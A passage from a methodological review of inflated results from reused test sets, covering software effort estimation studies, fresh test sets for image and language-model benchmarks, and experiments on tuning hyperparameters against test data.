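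The Desharnais result is more doubtful, if the researchers scored it the same way. It rests on 77 projects, which have about 10^23 possible subsets, so a search that chooses which projects to keep has far more freedom than one that chooses attributes. Suppose one old project overran badly for reasons that nobody recorded. Removing it improves the estimates for its neighbours, and the search favours the removal because it scores those estimates against the neighbours' actual efforts. If such overruns are common, the next project may overrun too, and the removal will have raised the method's measured accuracy without improving its estimates for new projects.

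In the earlier calculation for Desharnais, the best of 20 equally good methods looked about 14% better than it was. The 21% reduction from selecting attributes is not much larger. The 41% reduction is harder to explain by luck, but the search behind it could also compare many more options. The small p-values don't rule out luck, because the test treated the 77 errors as if they came from unseen projects.

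Tuning on the test projects can reverse a ranking. Shepperd and MacDonell cite a defect prediction study whose results reversed when other researchers repeated it with a properly separate test set.

Shepperd now warns against choosing attributes on all the data before splitting it. His 1997 study with Schofield may have had a milder form of this problem. According to Kirsopp and colleagues, the original ANGEL tried every subset of attributes and judged each one by leave-one-out cross-validation on the whole dataset. Shepperd admits that he and Schofield had a preferred outcome, which may have subconsciously influenced their analysis. He also admits that they reported the best result without showing how much the results varied.

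### Newer methods against simple or old ones

A new method can look good because its inventors compared it with a weak one. Whigham and colleagues built a simple baseline that anyone could use. It is a linear regression with no settings to tune. It takes the logarithm or square root of each variable, or leaves it unchanged, whichever makes the values least skewed. They compared this baseline with the published results of two complicated methods from 2013 and 2014.

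| Dataset | Complicated method | Its MMRE | MMRE of the simple regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCOMO 81 | neural-network ensemble | 279% | 44% |
| Desharnais | neural-network ensemble | 47% | 39% |
| OrgAll | neural-network ensemble | 73% | 73% |
| COCOMO 81 | analogy hybrid | about 50% | 45% |
| Maxwell | analogy hybrid | about 60% | 48% |

One hybrid method combined analogy with clustering and swarm-based optimisation. Its inventors reported that it beat several methods, including linear regression, so they probably used regression without suitably transforming the data.

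The comparison is rough. Whigham and colleagues ran no significance tests, used different random splits from the original papers, and read the hybrid's figures off bar charts. MMRE may also have favoured their regression, because it favours low estimates and a model fitted to logarithms tends to predict the median effort, which is lower than the mean in skewed data. But the complicated methods clearly needed to be compared with a stronger baseline before anyone could call them an advance.

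Menzies and colleagues then compared several methods, including this regression, with COCOMO II, whose coefficients dated from 2000. They used leave-one-out on four datasets in the COCOMO format. Two of the newer methods clean up the data before looking for analogies. TEAK, from 2012, discards groups of past projects whose efforts vary too much. PEEKING2, from 2013, also compresses the attributes and replaces each cluster of projects with a typical one. The table gives the median error as a percentage of the error of random guessing, so lower is better.

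| Method | COCOMO 81 | NASA93 | COC05 | NASA10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCOMO II | 3 | 15 | 13 | 34 |
| COCOMO II, locally calibrated | 4 | 13 | 22 | 41 |
| Regression tree | 13 | 34 | 14 | 46 |
| TEAK | 15 | 37 | 33 | 87 |
| PEEKING2 | 19 | 43 | 34 | 100 |
| Regression of Whigham and colleagues | 75 | 53 | 94 | 90 |

The researchers grouped methods whose results they could not reliably tell apart, and COCOMO II was in the top group on every dataset, sometimes with other methods. Local calibration also worked well with only four to eight projects, and its results were at most a few percentage points worse on three of the four datasets.

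The earlier cautions still apply: all the data are in the COCOMO format, COCOMO II drew on COCOMO 81, and Boehm was a co-author. However, NASA10 includes projects completed up to a decade after COCOMO II was released. Menzies and colleagues also limit the finding to single methods, since combinations of methods might do better.

The comparison also favoured the old model. COCOMO II came with coefficients based on 161 projects, while most of its rivals were fitted only to the dataset at hand. For NASA10, that meant fitting a regression with 23 inputs to 16 training projects. A regression with more coefficients than projects has no unique best fit, so its failure there was predictable. The result is therefore better evidence that outside data helps than that old methods are superior. The researchers concluded that which data to collect may matter more than which method to use.

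COC05 is proprietary, so most researchers could never have tuned a method to it, while COCOMO 81 and NASA93 had been public for years. The errors of TEAK and PEEKING2 on COC05 (33% and 34%) fall between their errors on the two public datasets. This suggests that they did not owe much of their accuracy to overfitting on public data, but the evidence is weak because COC05 may be easier to predict. On NASA10, both methods matched or came close to random guessing, but the dataset has only 17 projects to learn from, and COCOMO II also had its worst result there.

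### Deep learning and story points

If small datasets were the main problem, results from larger ones should have held up better. Research on agile projects can test this because it has more data. Agile teams often rate each small task in *story points*, a rough scale of relative effort, and open-source projects publish thousands of these ratings. The researchers who built the Deep-SE prediction method collected 23,313 tasks from 16 such projects in August 2016. Deep-SE predicts the team's own estimate, not the hours the task eventually took.

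Deep-SE, published in 2019, is a neural network that reads a task's title and description and predicts its story points. GPT2SP, published in 2022, does the same with a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models. Its reported average errors were 6% to 47% lower than Deep-SE's when training and testing used tasks from the same project.

*Agile Effort Estimation* repeated the Deep-SE experiments with the original data, splits and code, then ran the method on a newer collection of 31,960 tasks from 26 projects. A second *Agile Effort Estimation* report did the same for GPT2SP on the original 16 projects. The baseline in the table below predicts the median story points of past tasks for every new task.

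| Method and source of the result | Projects | Lower average error than the median baseline | Significantly better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep-SE, original paper | 16 | 16 | 14 |
| Deep-SE, replication | 16 | 8 | 4 |
| Deep-SE, newer collection | 26 | 10 | 4 |
| GPT2SP, corrected code | 16 | 6 | 3 |

In total, Deep-SE was significantly better than the median in 8 of 42 cases, which cover 30 different projects because 12 appear in both collections. The original GPT2SP paper had reported significant improvements on all 16 of its projects. With the corrected code, the median baseline had the lowest average error on 8 of the 16, GPT2SP on 5 and Deep-SE on 3.

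The discrepancies came mostly from errors in code. GPT2SP's program miscalculated the average error, and its developers accepted the correction. In the Deep-SE study, the problem was mainly in the baselines. The replicators could reproduce the published results for the mean and median baselines only by adding one story point to every estimate, which neither the paper nor the wider literature justifies. For the Bamboo project, the original paper reported average errors of 0.74 for Deep-SE and 1.32 for the median, while the replication found 0.80 and 0.75.

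The Deep-SE code also lowered every unusually large story-point value to the project's 90th percentile. It did this before splitting the data, so it also changed the correct answers in the test set, including those for 68 tasks in one project. When the replicators capped only the training tasks, Deep-SE's average error on that project rose from 3.70 to 5.88 points, and the median baseline's rose from 4.28 to 6.19. Capping the test set had therefore made both methods look more accurate than they were. The Deep-SE paper didn't mention the cap, and its corresponding author said they had not meant to apply it to the test set.

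An error like this can spread when other researchers reuse the code. A 2021 study applied Deep-SE to 4,727 tasks from a healthcare data company and reported that Deep-SE beat the baselines. *Agile Effort Estimation* notes that the code would have capped the test answers there too, which may have given Deep-SE an unfair advantage if the baselines used the original values. Overfitting to a shared dataset couldn't explain such an advantage, because the data were new.

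Another experiment in the original paper trained Deep-SE on one project and tested it on another. In 11 of the 16 pairs, more than 97% of the training tasks dated from after the test project began, so a team starting that project could not have used them. When the replicators used only earlier tasks for training, Deep-SE had a higher average error than simply predicting the median in all five projects they tested.

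Deep-SE also looked better because it was compared with a weak classifier. The original paper reported that Deep-SE beat this older, text-based classifier on all eight projects used for the comparison. In the replication, the classifier's average error was identical to the median baseline's on five of those eight projects and on 14 of the 26 in the newer collection. It had probably learned to predict the same value for nearly every task.

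The projects averaged nearly 1,500 tasks each, so luck should have affected these results much less than those on Desharnais. But a large dataset doesn't correct a mistake in the code or a weak baseline. When the replicators enlarged Deep-SE's training sets about tenfold on average with tasks from the same organisation's other projects, its error fell on only 5 of 18 projects. They suspect that similar wording is a poor guide to effort. In one project, five related tasks, most about the same messaging software, were rated from 1 to 8 points.

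These replications date from 2022 and provide little evidence of how well a current language model would estimate story points. Testing one on the same 16 projects would risk contamination, because the tasks and their ratings have been public since 2016 or earlier and may be in the model's training data.

### The causes of the inflated results

Most of these failures fit one of the six causes listed at the start. The list doesn't include a missing baseline, which is most like a faulty measure because an error figure means little without something to compare it with.

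| Published claim | What went wrong | Cause | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusting towards the average improves analogy | no baseline; both methods worse than guessing | faulty measure | high |
| Analogy beats regression on Telecom | MMRE reversed the ranking | faulty measure | high |
| Selecting attributes and projects greatly improves analogy on Desharnais | the reported score probably guided the search | selection bias | moderate |
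| Deep-SE beats the median on all 16 projects | baseline estimates off by one; test answers capped | faulty code | high |
| GPT2SP beats the median on all 16 projects | error in the accuracy calculation | faulty code | high |
| Newer methods improve on COCOMO II | unknown | undetermined | – |

The Desharnais search could also count as partly scoring on training data, since every project's effort influenced the choice. Selection bias describes it better, because each score was computed with leave-one-out, and the bias came from keeping the lowest one.

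The first five failures could all have happened on a private dataset that nobody had used before, so none of them is evidence of adaptive overfitting. But they don't show that there was none. A careful reader can find a coding error or a bad measure in a single paper, but adaptive overfitting rarely leaves traces there. Reanalyses of individual papers will therefore find the other causes more easily, even if overfitting is common.

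None of these studies separates the effect of the community's reuse of data from the effects of bad measures, missing baselines, tuning on test cases and coding errors. To do so, a study would correct those faults, then compare the same methods on the reused projects and on new projects of the same kind. The Deep-SE replication came closest, because it used corrected code and a newer collection that mixes old and new projects. The original researchers had already tested Deep-SE on 14 of the collection's 26 projects, counting the two that appeared only in their comparison with the older classifier.

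| Projects in the newer collection | Number | Deep-SE had a lower average error than the median | Significantly better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used in the original paper | 14 | 6 | 3 |
| Not used in it | 12 | 4 | 1 |

Deep-SE did slightly better on the projects its designers had used, as we would expect from overfitting, but the difference could be due to chance. If the four significant wins had been distributed at random among the 26 projects, at least three would have been in that group more than a third of the time. The network is also trained anew on each project, so only choices about its design could carry over from the old projects to these results. The comparison covers one team's work on one method, whereas researchers have been testing methods on Desharnais and COCOMO 81 for decades.

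## Fresh test sets for reused AI benchmarks

The newer collection in the Deep-SE replication had 26 projects, too few to tell overfitting from chance. AI researchers have run the same kind of check with thousands of cases. They build a *fresh test set* by repeating the procedure used to create an old benchmark, then score existing models on both sets. If the models fitted the old test cases too closely, their scores should fall on the fresh set, and their ranking may change.

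### What the slope reveals

A model that scores 90% on the old set and 80% on the new one may have lost those ten points for several reasons. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, split the fall into three parts:

old score − new score = (old score − A) + (A − B) + (B − new score)

A is the accuracy the model would have on an unlimited supply of cases like the old ones, and B is the same for cases like the new ones. The difference between the old score and A contains adaptive overfitting and ordinary luck. The difference between A and B is distribution shift, for example because the new cases are harder. The difference between B and the new score is luck in drawing the new sample, which rarely exceeds one percentage point with 10,000 cases.

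Scores from many models built in different years help to work out A and B, which can't be done from one model's two scores. Suppose an early model got 70% on the old set and a later one got 90%. If the new cases are simply harder, the two might get 60% and 80%, which keeps the later model 20 points ahead. If half of the later model's gain came from fitting the old test cases, the two might get 60% and 70%. In a graph of new scores against old ones, the slope is 1 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. Later designers had more old scores to learn from, so adaptive overfitting should produce a slope below 1.

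### CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Researchers had tuned image classifiers on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, for almost a decade. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues first tried to measure the effect in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), where a range of neural networks lost 4 to 10 points of accuracy on new pictures. The 2019 study covered both benchmarks and more models. For CIFAR-10, the team drew 2,000 pictures from the collection that had supplied the originals, and two team members did the labelling that students had done for the original set. For ImageNet, they took 10,000 photos from the website Flickr, uploaded at about the same time as the originals, and paid online workers to check them under the original instructions.

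| Benchmark and model | Old score | New score | Drop | Old rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, random features (an older method) | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 | 31 | 31 |
| CIFAR-10, best network | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 | 1 | 1 |
| ImageNet, AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 | 64 | 64 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 | 21 | 21 |
| ImageNet, PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 | 1 | 3 |

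Every model lost accuracy on the new test sets, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the rankings hardly changed. Each point a model gained on the old test set came with an average gain on the new one of 1.69 points for CIFAR-10 and 1.11 for ImageNet. Adaptive overfitting would have made the gains on the new sets smaller than those on the old.

A model near 100% has little room to fall, though, so a slope above 1 doesn't show that later models coped better with new pictures. Recht and colleagues allow for this with a simple model in which each classifier has a skill, each picture has a difficulty, and the chance of a correct answer depends on the difference. If difficulty follows a normal curve, making every picture harder by the same amount moves every classifier the same distance along the curve. Measured this way, both CIFAR-10 models in the table fell by 0.45 standard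 deviations, so the slope is 1. On ImageNet, AlexNet fell by 0.31 and PNASNet by 0.36. If PNASNet had fallen only as far as AlexNet, it would have scored about 1.5 points higher on the new photos. That difference could come from a little overfitting or from a wider spread of difficulty in the new set.

The new photos were probably harder. Recht and colleagues built three versions of the ImageNet test from the same pool of candidates, choosing photos by the share of workers who agreed that a photo showed its class. That share averaged 71% for the original photos.

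| How the team chose the new photos | Average share of workers who agreed | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| to match the original photos | 73% | −11.8 |
| at least 70% agreement | 85% | −3.2 |
| the ten with most agreement in each class | 93% | +2.1 |

All three sets had correct labels, yet average accuracy varied by 14 points between them. The matched set had nearly the same agreement as the original photos but was not equally hard. One possible reason is that as few as ten workers judged each photo, so some photos would have reached a given level of agreement by luck. A pool of unfiltered photos may have contained more of these.

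The slope also can't reveal overfitting that inflates every model's score on the old test set by the same amount. Recht and colleagues acknowledge this and say that ruling out such overfitting would require a new test set drawn at random from the same cases as the old one.

### The lost MNIST digits

MNIST, a set of handwritten digits from the 1990s, came close to providing a fresh test set. Its creators prepared 60,000 test digits but released only 10,000, and the other 50,000 were lost. Yadav and Bottou (2019), in *Cold Case*, reconstructed them from the original archive of handwriting. Researchers had tuned their methods on the released 10,000 for twenty-five years without seeing the rest.

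| Method | Error on the 10,000 old digits | Error on the 50,000 recovered digits |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 2.95% | 3.19% |
| Support vector machine | 1.47% | 1.80% |
| LeNet-5 (an early neural network) | 0.82% | 1.08% |
| VGG-11 (a newer network) | 0.37% | 0.53% |
| Best combination of networks | 0.24% | 0.32% |

All ten methods with published figures, including these five, had higher error rates on the recovered digits, but by no more than about 0.4 points. The best method stayed the best, and only two pairs of adjacent methods in the ranking swapped places. The best number of neighbours was also the same on both sets.

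Even this small increase may not be due to overfitting. Yadav and Bottou found that the old test set was not a random sample of the 60,000. Nearly half of it came from 48 employees of the US Census Bureau, whose digits were unusually clean. The recovered digits come from many more writers, some of whom probably wrote less neatly.

Yadav and Bottou think the ranking survived because researchers compared methods on the same digits. Suppose one method makes 200 errors on 10,000 digits and another makes 170. If they disagree on only 50 digits, with the second right on 40 of them, its lead remains convincing after more than 4,500 such comparisons. But after only 50 experiments, the margin of error on the first method's error rate would be half a percentage point either way, more than the 0.3-point gap between the two methods. This calculation assumes that researchers planned the comparisons in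 advance, but it shows why they can still rank methods correctly on a reused test set after the scores have become unreliable.

### Kaggle competitions

Kaggle contests are a better experiment, because the site usually divides the test cases at random into a public and a private part. Contestants see only their public score until the contest ends, and the winner is whoever has the best private score. When the division is random, there is no distribution shift, so a gap between the two scores must come from overfitting or luck.

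*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, by Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, compared public and private scores in 120 classification contests with at least 1,000 submissions each. In the 34 contests scored by accuracy, the average gap was mostly within two points, and the private score was about as likely to be higher as the public one. The contest with the most submissions, 35,247, had no visible overfitting. In another large contest, the top tenth of submissions scored about one point too high on the public cases.

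A stricter test did find some signs of overfitting. In the four busiest contests, gaps too large to be chance were most common among the top tenth of submissions and least common among teams' first submissions, as expected if there was overfitting. But the test treated submissions as independent, and with so many test cases even a tiny gap counts as statistically significant.

Five of the 34 contests had clearly higher public scores:

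| Kaggle's contest number | Problem with the test set |
|---|---|
| 12598 | division into public and private cases not random |
| 3641 | about 4,000 cases, but from only seven people |
| 12681 | 90 public cases |
| 12349 | 209 private cases |
| 5903 | 100 private cases |

Roelofs and colleagues do not attribute these gaps to adaptive overfitting, partly because the gap shrank among the very best submissions, which should have been the most overfitted. Luck could also explain the gaps in the small contests. A score of 70% on 90 cases has a standard error of 4.8 points, and averaging thousands of submissions doesn't remove this error because they all face the same 90 cases. But the same noise would hide real overfitting, so the study is strong evidence about large test sets and almost none about sets the size of Desharnais. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test cases as a reasonable minimum,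 and they leave open whether contests to predict a quantity, as in effort prediction, show more overfitting.

Individual contestants can overfit. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* describes a physics contest with nearly 2,000 participants in which one team adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score. The team led the public leaderboard but finished eighth. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) shows more contests with large gaps between public and final results, but it selected some of them for having the largest gaps, so they don't show how common the problem is.

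### Why reuse did so little damage

In theory, adaptive reuse could have inflated these scores far more. One explanation for why it didn't is that researchers mostly test similar models, so a lucky test set raises many scores together. Mania and colleagues found this similarity among ImageNet models. They also found it in two large automatic searches on CIFAR-10, one over settings and one over network designs, which helps to explain why trying huge numbers of models led to so little overfitting.

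A second explanation is that overfitting takes more queries when there are many possible answers, though only the plausible ones count. Feldman and colleagues' attack on ImageNet worked best when it chose between an existing classifier's two best guesses for each photo, which makes the benchmark close to a yes/no test. Even then, the attack gained only about 3 points.

The number of classes can't be the main reason for the low overfitting, because MNIST and CIFAR-10 have only ten classes and many Kaggle contests probably had two. Forty of the 120 contests were scored with AUC, which is normally used for yes/no outcomes, and these also showed little overfitting. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) still attributes most of the fall in accuracy on the rebuilt CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets to distribution shift, and cites similarity between models as a protection against overfitting.

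Large real improvements probably also helped keep the rankings stable. AlexNet and PNASNet are 26 points apart on the old ImageNet test, where the standard error is about 0.2 points, so luck could not plausibly reverse their order. Small leads were less reliable, even on ImageNet. PNASNet beat the fourth-ranked model by 0.4 points on the old test but tied with it at 72.2% on the new one.

### New questions for language models

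A language model may have seen the old questions in training, so a lower score on new ones can reflect contamination, adaptive overfitting, or both. A fresh test set alone can't distinguish between these causes.

An early check used GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school arithmetic problems that OpenAI released in 2021. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Zhang, Da and colleagues paid people to write a new set, GSM1k, without help from any language model. They matched it to GSM8K on the number of solution steps and the size of the answers, and kept 1,205 problems.

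They also checked that the two sets were equally hard for people. Given four old problems and one new one, annotators identified the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones, so the new set was, if anything, slightly easier.

Some models still scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k. For a model with 70% accuracy, the standard error of the difference between the two sets is about 1.8 points, so a gap of 8 points is unlikely to be due to chance, but a gap of 2 or 3 easily could be. Scores dropped for the Phi and Mistral families at almost every model size, but hardly dropped for the leading models of the time.

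Memorised questions probably explain part of the gap, since models that assigned a higher probability to the old test's text tended to drop further (r² = 0.36). But Zhang and colleagues doubt that cleaner training data explains the leading models' results. The largest Mistral model was the only one in its family with no gap, and its developers are unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. A strong enough model may have learned to solve these problems whether or not it had seen the answers. Even Phi-2, which dropped 6 points, solved more than half of the new problems.

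*Excess Separability* (2026) notes that such gaps could also come from imperfect matching between the new and old questions, or from models getting used to the style of GSM8K without memorising any question. Matching is a problem for every comparison of this kind. *Benchmark Inflation* (2024), for example, measured gaps for 20 models on a rebuilt part of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and checked whether the new questions could be told apart from the old ones.

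By 2026, leading models had nearly perfect scores on grade-school arithmetic, so researchers turned to harder questions. In *VeRA*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) used problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a yearly contest for strong high-school students. They had a language model turn each problem into a small program that changes the numbers, names and wording and computes the new answer, so people didn't have to write new problems. Experts accepted all 220 AIME and Beyond-AIME items they checked. Beyond-AIME is a less widely used set that is at least as hard. The table gives the average accuracy of 16 models.

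| Source of the problems | Original problems | Originals | New versions | Change in points | Models that fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 94.85% | 95.20% | +0.35 | 1 |
| Beyond-AIME | 100 | 58.34% | 57.30% | −1.04 | 10 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 79.21% | 72.13% | −7.08 | 16 |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 84.46% | 70.25% | −14.21 | 16 |

Cheng and colleagues attribute the AIME falls to familiarity with the original problems. The only clear falls were on problems that were both hard and widely available, and scores fell twice as far for the year that had been public longer. The same pattern appeared when two other language models wrote the programs. This is good evidence, but each year has only 30 problems, so a fall of 14 points amounts to about four of them. The published margin of error (11.4 to 17.0 points) reflects variation between the models, not chance in which problems became harder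 when the numbers changed.

GLM-4.6 fell from a tie for fourth to twelfth on AIME 2024, and MiniMax M2 lost 29 points. The rank correlation between old and new scores was 0.81, but only 0.71 on GSM8K, where average accuracy hardly changed. When many models have similar scores, small random differences can reorder them, so a change in rank is not always a sign of overfitting.

Comparing old contests with a new one avoids the need to rewrite problems, but the two sets may again differ in difficulty. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) tested one model on problems from 1983 to 2024 and on the 30 from 2025, which appeared after its training ended. Accuracy was 58.5% on the old problems and 36.7% on the new ones. The paper attributes the drop to unfinished answers, because the model finished only 11 of the new problems, all correctly. That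 doesn't rule out memorisation, since a model may well reach an answer sooner on a problem it has seen before. Newer contests may also be harder.

Programming benchmarks show similar falls. MaxxBench changes the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks from DeepSWE, a set of software tasks for AI agents. When *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) repeated the comparison between original and changed tasks, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0% but stayed ahead. The changes may have made the tasks harder as well as less familiar, and only direct evidence of leaked questions could show how much of the fall was due to recall.

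DeepSWE looked like a fresh test when it appeared. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, leading models were within 30 points of each other on the older SWE-Bench Pro but spread across 70 points on DeepSWE, and Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 39% to zero. The article suggests that contamination had raised some weaker models' scores on the older test. But DeepSWE was also built differently, and a harder test can spread scores out without any contamination.

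*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested models on the same 80 programming problems in Python and in five obscure programming languages. The best models solved all of the problems in Python, but at most 11% in the obscure languages. A change of conditions alone can therefore cause a large drop in scores, so a drop on new material doesn't necessarily mean that anyone overfitted the old test.

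### How effort data differ

Effort datasets lack most of the protection against overfitting that large benchmarks have, mainly because the two differ in test size and in the size of real gains.

| | ImageNet | Desharnais |
|---|---|---|
| Test cases | 50,000 | 77 |
| Standard error of a score | about 0.2 points | about 13% of the average error |
| Example of an improvement | 26 points, from AlexNet to PNASNet | 6%, from averaging three models |
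| Improvement divided by standard error | over 100 | about half |
| Possible answers | 1,000 classes | any number of hours |

The comparison is a little unfair, because the ImageNet figure covers years of progress and comparing methods on the same projects cancels some of the noise. But even the 41% reduction from searching for the best attributes and projects, which luck may have inflated, is only about three standard errors. The method with the best score is usually a better method when real gains are large, but when they are smaller than the noise, it often scored best by luck, and later researchers may then build on it.

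Effort prediction mostly lacks the protection against overfitting that comes from having many possible answers. An effort estimate is either too high or too low, so if raising it reduces the average error, the researcher knows which way to adjust it. The actual efforts are also public, as are the answers to MNIST and CIFAR-10, but a person can read all 77 Desharnais projects in a few minutes and remember the difficult ones.

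Similarity between methods is harder to judge. Analogy, regression and decision trees differ more from one another than the neural networks that dominate ImageNet do, so their errors should be less alike. However, a few very large projects produce large errors for almost any method. Mania and colleagues measured how closely image classifiers agree, but nobody seems to have done the same for effort prediction methods.

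Effort researchers have probably tested fewer methods on Desharnais than AI researchers have tested on ImageNet. Testing fewer methods reduces overfitting only slightly, because the amount by which luck raises the best score depends much more on the size of the test set than on the number of methods.

A fresh test set for Desharnais would be hard to build, because nobody can go back and collect more Canadian projects from the 1980s. Even an unlimited supply of new projects might not show whether a method had overfitted, because its score on the original 77 would still have a standard error of about 13%. If the method did 14% worse on the new projects, roughly the inflation calculated earlier for the best of 20 methods, it might have overfitted, or the original projects might have been easier. Comparing many methods would help, but only if their relative errors changed by more than the noise.

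### Language-model benchmarks of similar size

Some current benchmarks are as small as effort datasets. The table gives the standard error for a model with a true accuracy of 80%.

| Test | Cases | Standard error in points |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST or CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 0.4 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 1.1 |
| ARC Prize private set | 100 | 4.0 |
| DeepSWE tasks in the MaxxBench comparison | 89 | 4.2 |
| AIME, one year | 30 | 7.3 |

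By 2024, the organisers of the ARC Prize, a contest on visual puzzles, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 hidden tasks, according to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), and they acknowledged the risk of overfitting. The puzzles have so many possible answers that lucky guesses are rare, which is one advantage over software effort data.

A private test set can still be too small to give precise results. *MS MARCO* (2021), on a benchmark for search engines, compared a public leaderboard based on 5,793 queries with results on 45 private ones. The leading system's expected rank on the private queries was third or fourth, depending on the measure. The drop could be due to overfitting, but with 45 queries it could just as well be noise.

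AIME is the benchmark most like software effort data, because it has few cases, public answers and small gaps between the leading methods. Cheng and colleagues also scored their 16 models on 14 problems from the second 2024 AIME exam, with five attempts at each problem. The top four models were within 1.4 percentage points of each other, a difference of one answer out of 70.

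## Controlled experiments on tuning against a test set

Scores can fall on new questions for several reasons, including chance when there are only 30 AIME problems or 77 software projects. Experiments remove much of the doubt about the cause because the researcher controls the size of the test set, the number of models tried and the amount of feedback given. The researcher then measures the inflation by comparing test scores with scores on similar cases that weren't used to choose the model.

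### Choosing training settings on the test set

Training a neural network requires choosing settings, or *hyperparameters*, such as how far each training step changes the network. The standard textbook advice is to choose them on a separate validation set, but many researchers use the same cases to choose settings and to report accuracy. BERT's developers did this with their influential language model, and so does the official ImageNet example for PyTorch, a popular programming library.

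In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, three researchers at Delft University of Technology measured how much this practice inflates accuracy. They trained 36,000 models, using eight network designs on each of five benchmarks, with 30 runs per design. In each run they:

1. drew a random training set and split the unused cases into a validation set and a test set of equal size;
2. trained 30 models with randomly chosen settings;
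3. picked the model with the best validation score and the model with the best test score;
4. compared the test scores of those two models.

The validation and test sets are the same size and come from the same source, so models picked on either one are equally good on average. The average difference in the last step is therefore the inflation.

| Benchmark | Test cases | Average inflation (points) | Standard error of one score (points) | Runs with no inflation |
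|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE (does one sentence follow from another?) | 509 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 26% |
| MNIST-1D (signals derived from digits) | 736 | 1.1 | 1.8 | 41% |
| MRPC (do two sentences mean the same?) | 750 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 13% |
| CoLA (is a sentence grammatical?) | 1,763 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 20% |
| CIFAR-10 | 11,040 | 0.12 | 0.2 | 48% |

The inflation was between about half and one standard error. If the 30 models had been equally good and their luck independent, the best would have scored about two standard errors too high. The Delft researchers explain the difference by pointing to the last column, which shows that one combination of settings was often the best on both sets. When that happened, there was nothing to gain from looking at the test set.

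On CIFAR-10, all of the gain from picking models by test score disappeared on independent data. On the 2,000 new pictures that Recht and colleagues collected, the models picked by validation score averaged 86.16% and those picked by test score averaged 86.12%. Picking models by their scores on the new pictures gave 86.55%, but that figure would also be inflated because the same pictures were used to pick the models and to score them.

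The effect that the Delft researchers call adaptive overfitting is selection bias, because none of the 30 combinations depended on an earlier score. They found it statistically significant for all 40 pairs of design and benchmark, but that means little because the model with the best test score can never score below the other model on the test set.

The ranking of the eight designs, which matters more for a leaderboard, hardly changed. It stayed the same on three benchmarks, and one pair of nearly tied designs swapped places on each of the other two. The researchers conclude that tuning on the test set does little harm to comparisons if everyone does it. Comparisons suffer more when only some developers do it. BERT came fifth on RTE with 67.9%, but it would have scored 69.6% and come third if its developers alone had tuned on the test set.

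### Test sets of 100 and 200 cases

The smallest test set in the Delft experiment had 509 cases, far more than most effort datasets. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) reanalysed an earlier experiment that used smaller test sets. It ran 14,400 searches, each trying 500 random settings on one of ten yes/no classification tasks. In the simplest version, a search chose its settings using a fifth of the data. The chosen model's accuracy was then measured on another 5,000 cases.

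The table shows the inflation in accuracy implied by their statistical model for Elastic Net, a simple linear method, and CatBoost, a flexible method that combines many decision trees.

| Cases in the dataset | Cases used to choose settings | Elastic Net (points) | CatBoost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100 | 3.0 | 5.1 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 1.7 | 3.8 |
| 5,000 | 1,000 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

These are rough estimates, since the statistical model assumes that dataset size matters equally for every method. They are probably a little low, because the winning model trained on all the data before its final test. Replacing the single split with five repeats of five-fold cross-validation cut the inflation by about 2.8 points on average.

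An inflated score is harmless to a user if the search still picked a good model. Schneider and colleagues therefore also measured *overtuning*, which occurs when a search gives up a good setting for one that scores better in validation but does worse on new cases. For example, if the default settings have a true error of 20%, and the search reaches settings with 15% but finally chooses settings with 16%, it has lost a fifth of its gain. Across seven collections of tuning results, about 60% of searches lost nothing, while about 10% lost more than their entire gain and ended up with settings worse than the defaults. These shares leave out the many searches that never found a noticeable improvement.

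Longer searches overtuned more often, though the risk levelled off. *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters* (2024) warns that overtuning may become visible only after a search has tried many settings, so the 30 tried per run in the Delft experiment may be too few to reveal it. When the Delft researchers reran one design with 100 settings and 10,000 test cases, the two ways of choosing still agreed in 53% of runs.

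Effort models predict a quantity, but neither experiment tested that kind of prediction. Other evidence conflicts on whether overfitting is worse for predicted quantities. The Delft researchers cite a 2021 review which suggests that it may be. Schneider and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment on 64 datasets in which overfitting was milder for predicted quantities than for yes/no tasks.

### Why a short description limits overfitting

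In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, three researchers at Amazon propose a general reason why reusing a test set does so little damage. They argue that successful methods are usually easy to describe, and that a short description cannot contain the peculiarities of a test set.

Suppose a researcher tries models on a test set for a year, then sends a colleague ten yes/no answers about how to build the best one. The colleague has the training data but has never seen the test set. Only 1,024 messages are possible, so the colleague could build at most 1,024 models. Someone could have listed all of these models before the year began, so the guarantee for models fixed in advance covers every one of them, however the researcher arrived at the message.

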